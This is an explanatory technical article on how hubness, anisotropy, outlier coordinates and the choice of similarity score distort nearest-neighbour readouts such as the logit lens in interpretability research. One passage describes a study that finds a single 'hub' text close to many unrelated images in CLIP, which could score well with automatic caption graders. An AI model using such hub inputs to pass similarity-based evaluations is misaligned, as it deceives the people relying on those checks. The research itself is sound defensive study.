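# How hubness and the choice of candidates distort nearest-neighbour readouts of model representations

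## What a nearest-neighbour readout computes

A nearest-neighbour readout is a method for interpreting a vector inside a neural network. It compares the vector with a large collection of labelled vectors, usually one for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and returns the labels of the closest few. If those labels are "clocks" and "belfry", a reader would guess that the vector has something to do with a church tower. The method takes little compute, needs no further labelled data and produces words, and it is now common in interpretability research, which tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. Safety auditors also use it to look for concepts that play a part in a model's processing but don't appear in its output.

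The obvious guess may well be right, but the same vector could have produced a different list with other candidates or another way of scoring them. To see how, we need to know where the vectors come from and how they are compared.

### Where the vectors come from

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix is a table with one row of numbers for each token, and the model begins by replacing each input token with its row. In the largest version of GPT-2, a row has 1,600 numbers, so each token becomes a point in a 1,600-dimensional space.

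In that version, these vectors then pass through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block computes a new vector and adds it to the one it received. The result at a given position is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Before the first layer it encodes little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it encodes a prediction of the next one.

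To produce that prediction, the model normalises the final vector (brings it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which again has one vector per token. This gives one number per token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

GPT-2 uses a single table for both embedding and unembedding, while many other models keep two. Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting the unembedding to undo the embedding, despite its name. They consider a model with no layers, which only looks up a token's vector in one table and scores it against the other. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, so "Barack" would lead to "Obama" rather than back to "Barack". A vector close to a row of the input table therefore resembles that row's token, whereas a high score against a row of the output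 table has more to do with making that token likely to come next.

The vector under study, called the query vector, is often the residual stream at some layer and position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists other vectors that researchers have read this way: the output of a single attention head, the weights through which a single neuron writes to the residual stream, and the features of sparse autoencoders. These features are directions that a separate network learns in order to split a model's activity into distinct concepts.

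### One procedure under several names

Several readouts have separate names and histories, but Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, point out that they share one recipe. Take a query vector h and a candidate set of n vectors r₁, …, rₙ, each with a label. Then:

1. Compute a score sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ) for every candidate.
2. Keep the k candidates with the best scores.
3. Return their labels.

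The number k is usually small, often five. The familiar readouts differ in their choice of candidate set and function f.

Embedding lookup uses the rows of the input embedding matrix as candidates and scores them by cosine similarity. It suits vectors that enter a language model without being token embeddings. For example, a vision-language model cuts a picture into patches and projects each patch into the token embedding space. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) look up the tokens nearest to these projected patches.

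The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix instead and scores by dot product. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), reasoning that since this matrix turns the last vector into words, it could also be applied to the vectors in the middle. In the same post, nostalgebraist cautions that this gives a partial view of what the vectors contain. The method assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the final one, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Vocabulary projection is the general name for readouts of this type.

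The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tries to do without that assumption. For each layer ℓ it computes a matrix J_ℓ, the average linear effect of a small change in the residual stream at that layer on the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions, over a thousand prompts. The scores are then

W_U · norm(J_ℓ h),

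with W_U for the unembedding matrix and norm for the final normalisation. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. One can also read the formula from the other end. Normalisation aside, it takes dot products between h and the rows of W_U J_ℓ, so the J-lens amounts to giving every layer its own set of candidate vectors while the labels stay the same.

LatentLens, a method from Krojer and colleagues, also changes the labels. They ran 2.99 million short image captions through a language model and stored the token vectors from eight of its layers, keeping at most twenty different vectors per vocabulary token. A query vector's neighbours are then words in context, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

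| Readout | Candidates | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup | rows of the input embedding matrix | cosine | token |
| Logit lens | vectors of the unembedding matrix | dot product, after the final normalisation | token |
| J-lens | unembedding vectors carried back to the query's layer | dot product, after the final normalisation | token |
| LatentLens | token vectors from a corpus of captions | cosine | word in its sentence |

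This is an old problem outside interpretability. Search engines solve it whenever someone types a query, and Bruch (2024) covers it in *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* as top-k retrieval. Bruch also states that the search is useful only if closeness between vectors implies similarity between the things they represent. The builder of a search engine can train the vectors to meet this condition, but an interpretability researcher uses vectors unchanged from a model trained to predict text, and these may not meet it.

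### Dot product, cosine and distance

Three scores cover nearly all practice. For a query q and a candidate u with d coordinates each, the dot product is

q · u = q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + … + q_d u_d.

Writing ‖u‖ for the length of u, which is the square root of u · u, the cosine similarity is

cos(q, u) = (q · u) / (‖q‖ ‖u‖).

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors q and u. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The Euclidean distance ‖q − u‖ is the straight-line distance between the two points, and under this measure the nearest neighbour is the candidate with the smallest value.

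Two dimensions are enough to make them disagree. Let the query be (3, 4), and let there be three candidates.

| Candidate | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (6, 2) | 6.32 | **26** | 0.822 | 3.61 |
| b = (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | **1** | 4.00 |
| c = (2, 2.2) | 2.97 | 14.8 | 0.996 | **2.06** |

The nearest neighbour is a by dot product, b by cosine, and c by distance. Candidate b points in exactly the same direction as the query but comes last on the other two scores because it is short.

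Bruch's book expands the squared distance between a query q and a candidate u as ‖q − u‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q · u + ‖u‖². Since ‖q‖² is the same for every candidate, ranking by distance is the same as ranking by q · u − ½‖u‖². Ranking by cosine is the same as ranking by q · u / ‖u‖. Dot product, cosine and distance therefore differ in how they treat the candidate's length. The plain dot product leaves the length in, so a long vector at a moderate angle to q can score higher than a short one pointing in exactly the same direction as q. Cosine divides the length out, and distance subtracts half its square.

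Distance is also the only one of the three whose ranking depends on the length of the query. Doubling the query to (6, 8) keeps its direction the same but changes the nearest candidate by distance from c to a. This complicates interpretability work, where the query and candidates often come from different places in the model. Fan and colleagues found that the patch vectors carrying image content match the length of vectors in the language model's middle layers, not the length of the token embeddings that embedding lookup compares them with.

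Bruch points out that under the dot product, a vector need not be its own best match. When b is the query, it scores 1 with itself, 2.96 with c and 5.2 with a. When c is the query, a again scores highest. In high dimensions the problem fades if the coordinates are independent draws from a distribution centred on zero. But in Bruch's tests on real data, a vector was usually its own best match in some collections and often was not in others.

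If every vector has length 1, Euclidean distance, cosine and dot product all select the same nearest neighbour. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) gives the short proof: for unit vectors, the dot product equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(q, u), so the candidate at the smallest distance always has the largest cosine. This agreement alone does not justify normalising every vector.

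Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models of the kind that recommender systems use, in which training depends only on the dot products between two sets of vectors. Under one common form of training, any coordinate can be stretched in one set and shrunk by the same factor in the other without changing the model's predictions, but this can change the cosines. In the toy example, doubling the query's first coordinate and halving each candidate's gives a query of (6, 4) and candidates of (3, 2), (0.3, 0.8) and (1, 2.2). The dot products are still 26, 5 and 14.8, but a now has a cosine of exactly 1, and b has dropped from 1 to 0.81, the lowest of the three.

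Bouhsine's paper replies to the one by Steck and colleagues. It accepts their result but attributes the problem to training. A model that normalises its vectors during training has no freedom to stretch them arbitrarily, but normalising them afterwards is too late because the stretching has already changed the angles. Language models usually score output tokens by dot product without first scaling the token vectors to unit length, so cosine over their embedding tables seems to be a case both papers warn about. It is less clear how much damage this does. The proof covers only linear models, and even among those, Steck and colleagues found that a different penalty during training removes the freedom and makes the cosines unique, though not necessarily meaningful. They expect similar trouble in deep networks but do not demonstrate it.

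The logit lens is better justified here, at least near the output, because it uses the same score as the model itself. This justification weakens with each earlier layer, because the model never applies the output table directly to the vectors there.

### What the list leaves out

If we delete b from the original three candidates, the nearest neighbour by cosine becomes c, with a similarity of 0.996, even though the query has not changed. A reader who sees only this answer cannot tell that there was a better match, and 0.996 looks as convincing as 1. Most concepts are missing from the candidates, as b is here, because a vocabulary contains only single tokens. A concept that takes a phrase to express has no row in the table, so the next-closest candidate takes its place in the list.

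Step two always returns k candidates, even when none of them is a good match. If we reverse the query to (−3, −4), it points away from all three candidates, but the procedure returns a as the top result by cosine, at −0.82. Without the score, a reader can't distinguish this result from a real match. Printing softmax probabilities instead of raw scores does little to help, because they sum to 1 over the candidates for any query.

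Embedding lookup returns neighbours even for vectors that carry nothing specific to the image. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of the patch vectors they examined are of this kind. Some of these, which they call sink tokens, are almost the same for every image. Across 1,000 random images, the averages of one group of sink tokens had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. The closest token to that group is "igh", and the closest to the other group is "jav". Others, which they call dead tokens, receive hardly any attention inside the model, and the lookup often returns punctuation and broken syllables for them. When Fan and colleagues removed both groups of sink tokens from the input of LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open vision-language model, its average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8.

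They sensibly used "igh" and "jav" as labels for tracking the two groups from layer to layer. It helped that the labels were gibberish. If the nearest row in the table had been "night", the same empty vector would have seemed to have a plausible interpretation.

Plausible words can also appear because of how the vectors are arranged. Some candidates are hubs, which are close to almost any query. Krojer and colleagues reported in November 2026 that in three of their models, a handful of caption words were the nearest neighbours of most image patches, whatever the picture showed. A reader who sees only five labels cannot tell such cases from a real match, or tell which part of the list comes from the model and which from the candidate pool, the score and the geometry.

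## Why a few candidates turn up in almost every list

Hubs like the LatentLens caption words were a known problem long before anyone used nearest neighbours to interpret language models. Engineers working on music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification had encountered them but offered little explanation of why they exist. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gave the first general explanation, and many later papers start from its definitions.

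### Counting places on the lists

The k-occurrence of a candidate, written N_k, is the number of query vectors that have it among their k nearest neighbours. A hub has a very high k-occurrence, and an anti-hub has a k-occurrence at or near zero. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2020) gives a common cut-off: a point is a hub if its k-occurrence is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

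In an invented example small enough to count by hand, the candidates are four words, each with a two-coordinate vector. The four query vectors all have 4 as their first coordinate and differ only in the second, which we can think of as how far north or south they lean. The table gives the dot products, with each query's top two in bold.

| Query | "place" (3, 0) | "area" (2, 0) | "north" (1, 2) | "south" (1, −2) |
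|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | **12** | 8 | **10** | −2 |
| (4, 1) | **12** | **8** | 6 | 2 |
| (4, −1) | **12** | **8** | 2 | 6 |
| (4, −3) | **12** | 8 | −2 | **10** |
| k-occurrence (k = 2) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The four lists have two entries each, so the k-occurrences add up to eight and their mean is 2. "Place" is on every list. It still fails the two-standard-deviation test, but only because no count can pass with just four candidates.

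Radovanović and colleagues measure how unequal the counts are by the skewness of their distribution,

S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³,

where μ is the mean k-occurrence, σ its standard deviation, and E an average over the candidates. Skewness is zero when the counts are symmetric around the mean, and large when a few candidates have counts far above it. Here the deviations from the mean are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Their cubes average 1.5, their squares also average 1.5, and the skewness is 1.5 / 1.5^1.5, or about 0.82.

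The Robin Hood index is easier to picture. It is the share of list places that would have to move from candidates with above-average counts to the others before all counts were equal:

H = ½ Σ |N_k − μ| / Σ N_k.

In the example this is ½ · 4 / 8 = 0.25. Two of the eight slots would have to move from "place", one to "north" and one to "south".

Skewness and the Robin Hood index need to be compared with a baseline. Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Are we describing the same sound?*, provide a random baseline for 150 terms that listeners had used to describe piano performances. With k = 8, skewness was 0.37 for the baseline, between 1.12 and 1.19 for three of the embedding models they tested, and 1.97 for a fourth, BGE. The Robin Hood index was 0.13 for the baseline and 0.39 for BGE.

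The baseline skewness can be far higher in a readout. Radovanović and colleagues compare each point in a data set with all the others, so their mean k-occurrence is always k. When queries and candidates are separate sets, the mean is k times the number of queries divided by the number of candidates. Suppose someone looks up five neighbours for each of 1,000 query vectors in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The lists contain 5,000 entries in total, so at least nine tokens in ten have a k-occurrence of zero. The skewness would be about 3.2 even if the lists were filled at random.

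Finding the hubs takes fewer comparisons than a full count. In *On Finding Hubs in High Dimensions with Sampling*, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small random sample of lists, because a strong hub will probably show up even there. On ADL1, a set of 51,116 points with very strong hubs, a 2% sample was enough to identify the ten largest.

### When near and far look alike

In a space with many dimensions, the nearest candidate may be hardly nearer than the farthest. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved this for a wide class of data. Write D_min for the distance from a query to its nearest point and D_max for the distance to its farthest. If the variance of the distances, relative to the square of their mean, shrinks to zero as dimensions are added, then for any ε > 0 the probability that

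D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min

approaches 1. This is distance concentration. With independent coordinates, it happens because the squared distance is a sum of d separate contributions. The sum grows in proportion to d while its standard deviation grows only like √d, so the relative differences between distances fade.

Their simulations show how quickly this happens. They placed a million points at random, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and averaged over 1,000 queries. The farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

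Real vectors can avoid this loss of contrast. When Beyer and colleagues generated points on a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast stayed about as strong as in two dimensions. Neighbours also stay meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one. Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, later proved the converse theorem, on when neighbours remain meaningful however many dimensions there are. The relevant dimension is therefore the intrinsic one, roughly the number of coordinates needed to reproduce the distances between the points. For GPT-2 vectors, this may be well below 1,600.

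When distances concentrate, candidates are almost equally far from the query, so a small disturbance can reorder the neighbour list. But concentration alone would cause errors that involve different candidates for different queries. Hubs appear only if something also favours the same candidates across queries.

### Closeness to the mean

Radovanović and colleagues looked for the cause in random data. They drew 10,000 points with independent coordinates, from either a uniform or a normal distribution, and found each point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. They measured the skewness of N₅ and the rank correlation between a point's N₅ and its distance from the mean of the data.

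| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform | Skewness, normal | Correlation, uniform | Correlation, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, no point was on more than about a dozen lists, and a point's position had almost no effect on how many lists it was on. In 100 dimensions, the largest hub in the normal data was on several hundred lists, and the hubs were the points closest to the mean.

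For the normal data in 100 dimensions, a typical point lies about 10 from the centre and about 14.1 from other points. A point two standard deviations closer to the centre, at about 8.6, lies on average 13.1 from the others. That difference of 1 is about one standard deviation, since the distances from any one point to the rest have a standard deviation of about 0.9. A nearest-neighbour list includes only the very closest candidates, at the extreme low end of that range, where being one standard deviation closer makes a point many times more likely to be included.

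For normally distributed data, Radovanović and colleagues prove that this difference in average distance keeps growing as dimensions are added, once there are enough of them. They don't formally prove that the difference skews N_k, so for a finite number of dimensions the evidence for that link comes from simulation.

The evidence also includes 50 real data sets, among them medical measurements, gene activity and text. With k = 10, skewness ranged from −0.15 to 8.80. The highest value came from 2,000 film reviews represented by word counts and compared by cosine. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension.

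A shuffling test also suggests that hubness increases with intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues permuted the values within each feature. This preserves each feature's distribution but destroys the dependence between features, which raises the intrinsic dimension to the number of features. Isolet1, a dataset of spoken letters, has 617 features but an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 14. Shuffling raised its skewness, the measure of hubness, from 1.13 to 6.48.

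Real data usually fall into clusters, with the hubs near the cluster centres. In one set of handwritten digits, k-occurrence had a correlation of only −0.11 with distance from the overall mean, but −0.69 with distance from the nearest cluster centre.

### The popularity term

A line of algebra separates the part of a score that makes hubs from the part that depends on the query. Let m be the mean of all the query vectors. For a query q and a candidate c, the dot product splits into

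q · c = m · c + (q − m) · c.

The first part, m · c, is the same for every query. The second part, (q − m) · c, averages to zero over the queries for every candidate, because q − m does. So m · c is the candidate's average score, or popularity term, and only (q − m) · c depends on the query.

In the example with four words, m is (4, 0). The popularity term is 12 for "place", 8 for "area", and 4 each for "north" and "south". The specific part is 0 for "place" and "area" on every query, so they match nothing that distinguishes one query from another. "Place" still tops all four lists because its popularity term is so large. For the query (4, 1), which leans slightly north, "north" has the largest specific part but comes third.

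For Euclidean distance, measuring both vectors from m gives

‖q − c‖² = ‖c − m‖² + ‖q − m‖² − 2 (q − m) · (c − m).

The middle term is the same for every candidate, and the last term averages to zero over the queries. A candidate's average squared distance to the queries is therefore its squared distance to the mean query, m, plus a constant, so candidates near m are closer to the queries on average. *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016) proves this for squared distance without assuming any particular distribution of the data.

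If we drop the terms that depend only on the query, ranking by distance is the same as ranking by (q − m) · c − ½‖c − m‖². The query-specific term, (q − m) · c, is the same as in the dot product, so the two scores differ only in their popularity terms.

| Score | Popularity term | Candidates it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | m · c | long vectors that point the same way as the mean query |
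| Cosine | m · c / ‖c‖ | vectors that point the same way as the mean query, whatever their length |
| Euclidean distance | −½‖c − m‖² | vectors close to the mean query |

(For cosine, m is the mean of the queries after scaling each to length 1, and the specific part is also divided by ‖c‖.)

The choice of score can change which candidates become hubs and how strong those hubs are. On Gisette, a collection of 6,000 handwritten digits, Dong and colleagues measured a skewness of 4.66 with Euclidean distance and 19.71 with the dot product.

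Hara and colleagues tested the popularity term by removing it. They drew 1,000 points from a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions and got a skewness of 2.83. After they subtracted each point's squared distance to the mean, the skewness fell to 0.38. For the dot product, moving the origin to the mean is enough, as *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs* (Suzuki, Hara and colleagues, 2013) had proposed. This doesn't help with Euclidean distance, because it leaves every distance unchanged.

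In these data sets the same points serve as queries and candidates, so both have the same mean. An interpretability readout usually takes queries and candidates from different places, and the algebra shows that the relevant mean is then that of the queries. A token vector at the edge of the vocabulary's cloud can therefore be a hub if the middle-layer vectors under study lie in that direction. The same token table can also have different hubs at different layers.

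The popularity term only partly explains why some candidates appear on many lists, because it is an average, while a place on a list depends on outranking other candidates for a particular query. Suppose half the queries lie at −10 on a line and half at +10, with candidates at −10, 0 and +10. The candidate at 0 has the smallest average squared distance, 100 against 200, but it is not the nearest neighbour of any query. In a preliminary study, *Explaining Hubness by the Expected k-occurrences*, Reyes (2025) also cautions that a central point need not have a high k-occurrence.

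Sometimes a popular candidate belongs on the lists. If every query comes from a text about churches, for example, "church" will have a high popularity term and should appear.

### Dimension or density

Low and colleagues argued in 2013 that hubs are caused by density gradients, meaning that points are more crowded in some regions than in others, and not by high dimension. In a normally distributed cloud of points, a point away from the centre has more points near it on its inner side, so its nearest neighbour tends to lie inward. Following these links from point to point leads towards the centre.

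Data spread evenly through a cube still produce hubs because the density drops to zero at the faces, and a point near a face can only have neighbours further in. In a three-dimensional unit cube, about 27% of points lie within 0.05 of a face. In 100 dimensions, more than 99.99% do.

The best evidence for this view comes from data with no edge and no centre, where high dimension alone does not produce hubs. Examples are points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, or through a cube whose opposite faces join up, so that a point leaving on one side re-enters on the other. Radovanović and colleagues cite proofs from the 1980s that several such arrangements produce no hubs even when the number of dimensions grows without limit. As the number of points and the number of dimensions both increase, the count of points that have a given point as their nearest neighbour approaches a Poisson distribution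 with mean 1, under which fewer than one point in 250 is the nearest neighbour of five or more others. In their own simulations, normally distributed data compared by cosine also had no marked hubs, even in 100 dimensions, because no direction was more central than any other.

Density gradients alone are not enough to produce strong hubs either. Normally distributed data have a density gradient in any number of dimensions, but the skewness in three dimensions was only 0.12. Geometry limits hubs in low dimensions because a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others on a line, five in a plane and eleven in three-dimensional space. Beyond that, the limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

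Hara and colleagues, with Radovanović among them, conclude that hubs need both a gradient and high dimension. That seems right, and the popularity term helps show how the two combine. For normal data under Euclidean distance, the variance across candidates is d on average for the specific part of the score and d/2 for the popularity term. Popularity therefore accounts for a third of the variation, whatever the dimension d.

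The number of dimensions affects how good a query's best specific match is. With 10,000 candidates in three dimensions, nearly every query has a candidate right beside it, which ranks above the central ones however popular they are. In 100 dimensions no candidate is close, and popularity is often enough to determine the order among poor matches. This also fits a theoretical result that Radovanović and colleagues mention, that hubs disappear when enough points are added and the number of dimensions stays fixed.

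This dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* notes that high-dimensional data without boundaries are rare in applications. Cosine similarity treats every vector as a point on a sphere, which has no boundary, but this prevents hubs only if the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere. Language models' vectors tend to crowd into similar directions.

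### What hubs push off the list

A hub distorts a list partly by taking a place that another candidate would have had. To get onto a list of five, it only has to beat the fifth-best match. If two hubs do this for most queries, most lists have three places left, and the candidates that would have come fourth and fifth are dropped. In the example with four words, the query (4, 1) returns "place" and "area", and the list doesn't show that "north" was next.

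Hubs also make the neighbour relation asymmetric. A hub can be on thousands of lists, but its own list has only k places, so most of the vectors whose lists include it are not on its list. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found this asymmetry in the vectors of Sentence-BERT, a model that turns whole texts into vectors for search and grouping. If a vector is explained by its closeness to a text, that text may well be just as close to many unrelated vectors.

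Comparisons between different kinds of data are especially vulnerable to hubs. OpenAI's CLIP places images and texts in one shared space, where a caption should land near the picture it describes. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, treat hubs in such spaces as a security weakness and look for a single text whose vector is close to those of many unrelated images. They see a practical threat to search and automatic evaluation. If a program grades captions by their similarity to the picture, a hub text could score well on pictures it does not describe. There is no simple cross-check, because a sentence cannot be compared with an image word by word.

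The popularity term may explain how such a text can exist. The images are the queries, and a text vector that points in the same direction as the mean of their vectors has a high average score against them. Embedding lookup in a vision-language model has much the same structure, with image patches as queries and word vectors as candidates.

Language models have hubs too, but not all of them are a problem. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) reports that the hubs that arise when a model predicts the next token need no correction, but that comparing the model's internal vectors by cosine or Euclidean distance carries a high risk of nuisance hubs.

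## How the shape of embedding spaces favours some tokens

In most language models the vectors cluster around a few directions, which researchers call anisotropy, and this allows hubs even under cosine similarity. Anisotropy is usually measured as the average cosine between randomly chosen token vectors, which is close to zero when the vectors are evenly spread. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports an average of 0.885 in the last layer of GPT-2. Anisotropy, differences in vector length and differences in training all favour some candidates over others, and how much they distort the results depends on the similarity score.

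### A shared offset

Suppose that every vector in a model is the sum of a common part m and a part of its own. Take two such vectors, x = m + u and y = m + v, whose own parts are unrelated, so that m, u and v are all at right angles to one another. Let each part have length 1. Then

x · y = m · m + m · v + u · m + u · v = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1.

Both x and y have length √2, so their cosine is 1 / (√2 · √2) = 0.5. They look moderately similar even though they share only m, the component common to every vector in the model. If m is r times as long as the individual parts, the cosine becomes r² / (1 + r²), which is 0.8 for r = 2 and 0.9 for r = 3.

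GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, has an offset of this kind. In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) found that GPT-J's input token vectors are about 2 long and that their mean lies 1.718 from the origin. A typical token is about 1 away from that mean. The average dot product between the vectors in a set equals the squared length of their mean, here 2.95. Dividing this by the product of two typical vector lengths, 2 × 2, gives a typical cosine of about 0.74 between two random GPT-J tokens.

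The post originally described the tokens as lying where two hollow shells intersect, one centred on the origin and the other on the mean. Commenters pointed out that any roughly normal distribution in so many dimensions gives such measurements if its centre is away from the origin. One commenter was surprised by how long the mean vector was, because the mean of many unrelated vectors should be much shorter than the vectors themselves.

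An offset makes cosines hard to interpret, since 0.74 no longer indicates a good match. It can also change the order of the list, depending on which score is used. In the next example, the query is m + u, with m and u of length 1 as before, and all three candidates contain m.

| Candidate | Its own part | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| related | length 1, cosine 0.3 with u | **1.3** | 0.65 | 1.18 |
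| unrelated | length 1, at right angles to u | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| nearly empty | length 0.1, at right angles to u | 1.0 | **0.70** | **1.00** |

The dot product ranks the related candidate first, because the offset adds the same amount to every score. Cosine and distance both rank first the candidate that contains almost nothing except the offset. Cosine divides by length, and this candidate is shorter than the others and points almost exactly along m. Under distance the offset cancels out, but the same candidate still ranks first because it is close to the mean. It has a large popularity term under both cosine and distance, although it has nothing in common with u.

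A full-length candidate's own part would need a cosine of about 0.41 with u to beat it by cosine. That is high for 4,096 dimensions, where the best of 50,000 random directions would not usually reach 0.1.

### Outlier dimensions

Sometimes most of the crowding comes from one or two coordinates. Since a cosine is a sum over coordinates, one can work out how much each of them contributes. For vectors u and v, coordinate i adds

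uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in four language models from 2018 and 2019 whose representations have 768 coordinates. In the final layer of XLNet, the coordinate that contributed most had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

A large coordinate that never changes would act like the offset above, raising all cosines without determining which pairs are most similar. To test whether the outliers also determined which pairs were most similar, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted them and recomputed the cosines. The last two columns of the table give the share of the variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

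| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Explained after deleting one | Explained after deleting three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate out of 768 therefore largely determined which tokens looked alike. Euclidean distance gave similar results. The input embeddings were much less affected. Deleting five of their coordinates left more than 99% of the variance explained in GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, and 77% in RoBERTa. A readout such as LatentLens, which takes its candidates from inside the model and compares them by cosine, is therefore more exposed to this problem than a comparison between input embeddings.

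An outlier coordinate in the query can distort the nearest-neighbour list even if the candidates have no outliers. If the query's value in one coordinate is 180, an extra 0.1 in a candidate's value there adds 18 to its dot product with the query. When most queries have that outlier, it raises the scores of the same candidates for all of those queries.

These coordinates often carry little information about meaning. Many respond to full stops or to the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Timkey and van Schijndel also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. This mismatch was smaller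 in BERT.

Standardising the vectors, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought their cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer. The last layers, which researchers had believed lose information about word meaning, then matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from the way researchers measured similarity. Subtracting the mean alone barely improved the match in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates also vary greatly from token to token.

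In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity scores on 19 models, using sentence pairs already labelled for how their meanings relate. In GPT-2, one coordinate accounted for 41% of the variance, and two random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. This is even higher than for single tokens, probably in part because these sentence vectors are averages over tokens, and averaging cancels individual differences and keeps what the tokens share.

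Parupudi calls a model crowded if its largest coordinate holds more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct answers by an average of 0.055 on the nine crowded models, but only 0.001 on the other ten. The best single alternative compares the rank order of the coordinates within each vector, so a huge value counts only as the highest rank. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine on the crowded models.

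To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each model. On the crowded models, this raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. This is good evidence that a few directions cause most of cosine's disadvantage, though the removed directions also contain other information.

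Nearly all the plain language models were crowded, though multilingual BERT was not. Most of the models fine-tuned for comparing texts were not crowded, but E5-Mistral, which was trained to be compared by cosine, was. Interpretability researchers mostly study plain language models, so they should expect crowding. The study did not examine neighbour lists, so it doesn't show how many entries would change.

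### Short rows

Under Euclidean distance, a candidate can become a hub just by being short. A vector near the origin is about as far from any query as the query is long, whatever direction the query points in. Two unrelated vectors of length ρ are about ρ√2 apart, while a vector near the origin is only about ρ from each of them. More exactly, expanding the squared distance shows that a candidate u is closer to the query q than a vector at the origin is only if

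cos(q, u) > ‖u‖ / (2‖q‖).

The cosine between the candidate and the query must exceed 0.5 if the two are equally long, but only 0.05 if the query is ten times as long. Short rows therefore matter most when someone looks for one token's nearest neighbours among the other tokens, and less when the query is a long vector from the residual stream.

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reports that 3,924 of the 248,320 rows in the input embedding matrix of Qwen 3.8-27B are shorter than half the median length. The shortest tenth of the rows contained the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the others.

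Many researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between a point and its nearest few neighbours. If those distances are almost equal, the estimate is high. Short rows in a token table produce this pattern because they are all about the same distance from a given token. Earlier work had reported that the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's token table grows with model size, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Quemy reproduced the increase, then removed the shortest tenth of the rows and got values between about 10 and 17 at every size.

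The controls make the explanation convincing. Removing the shortest tenth of the rows in the embedding table cut the estimate by 41% to 90% in eight of the eleven models tested this way, while removing a random tenth of the rows in those eight models raised it by 6% to 10%. In Pythia-160M, putting back a quarter of the removed rows restored nearly the whole effect. A few hundred rows were enough to fill the neighbour lists of a whole vocabulary.

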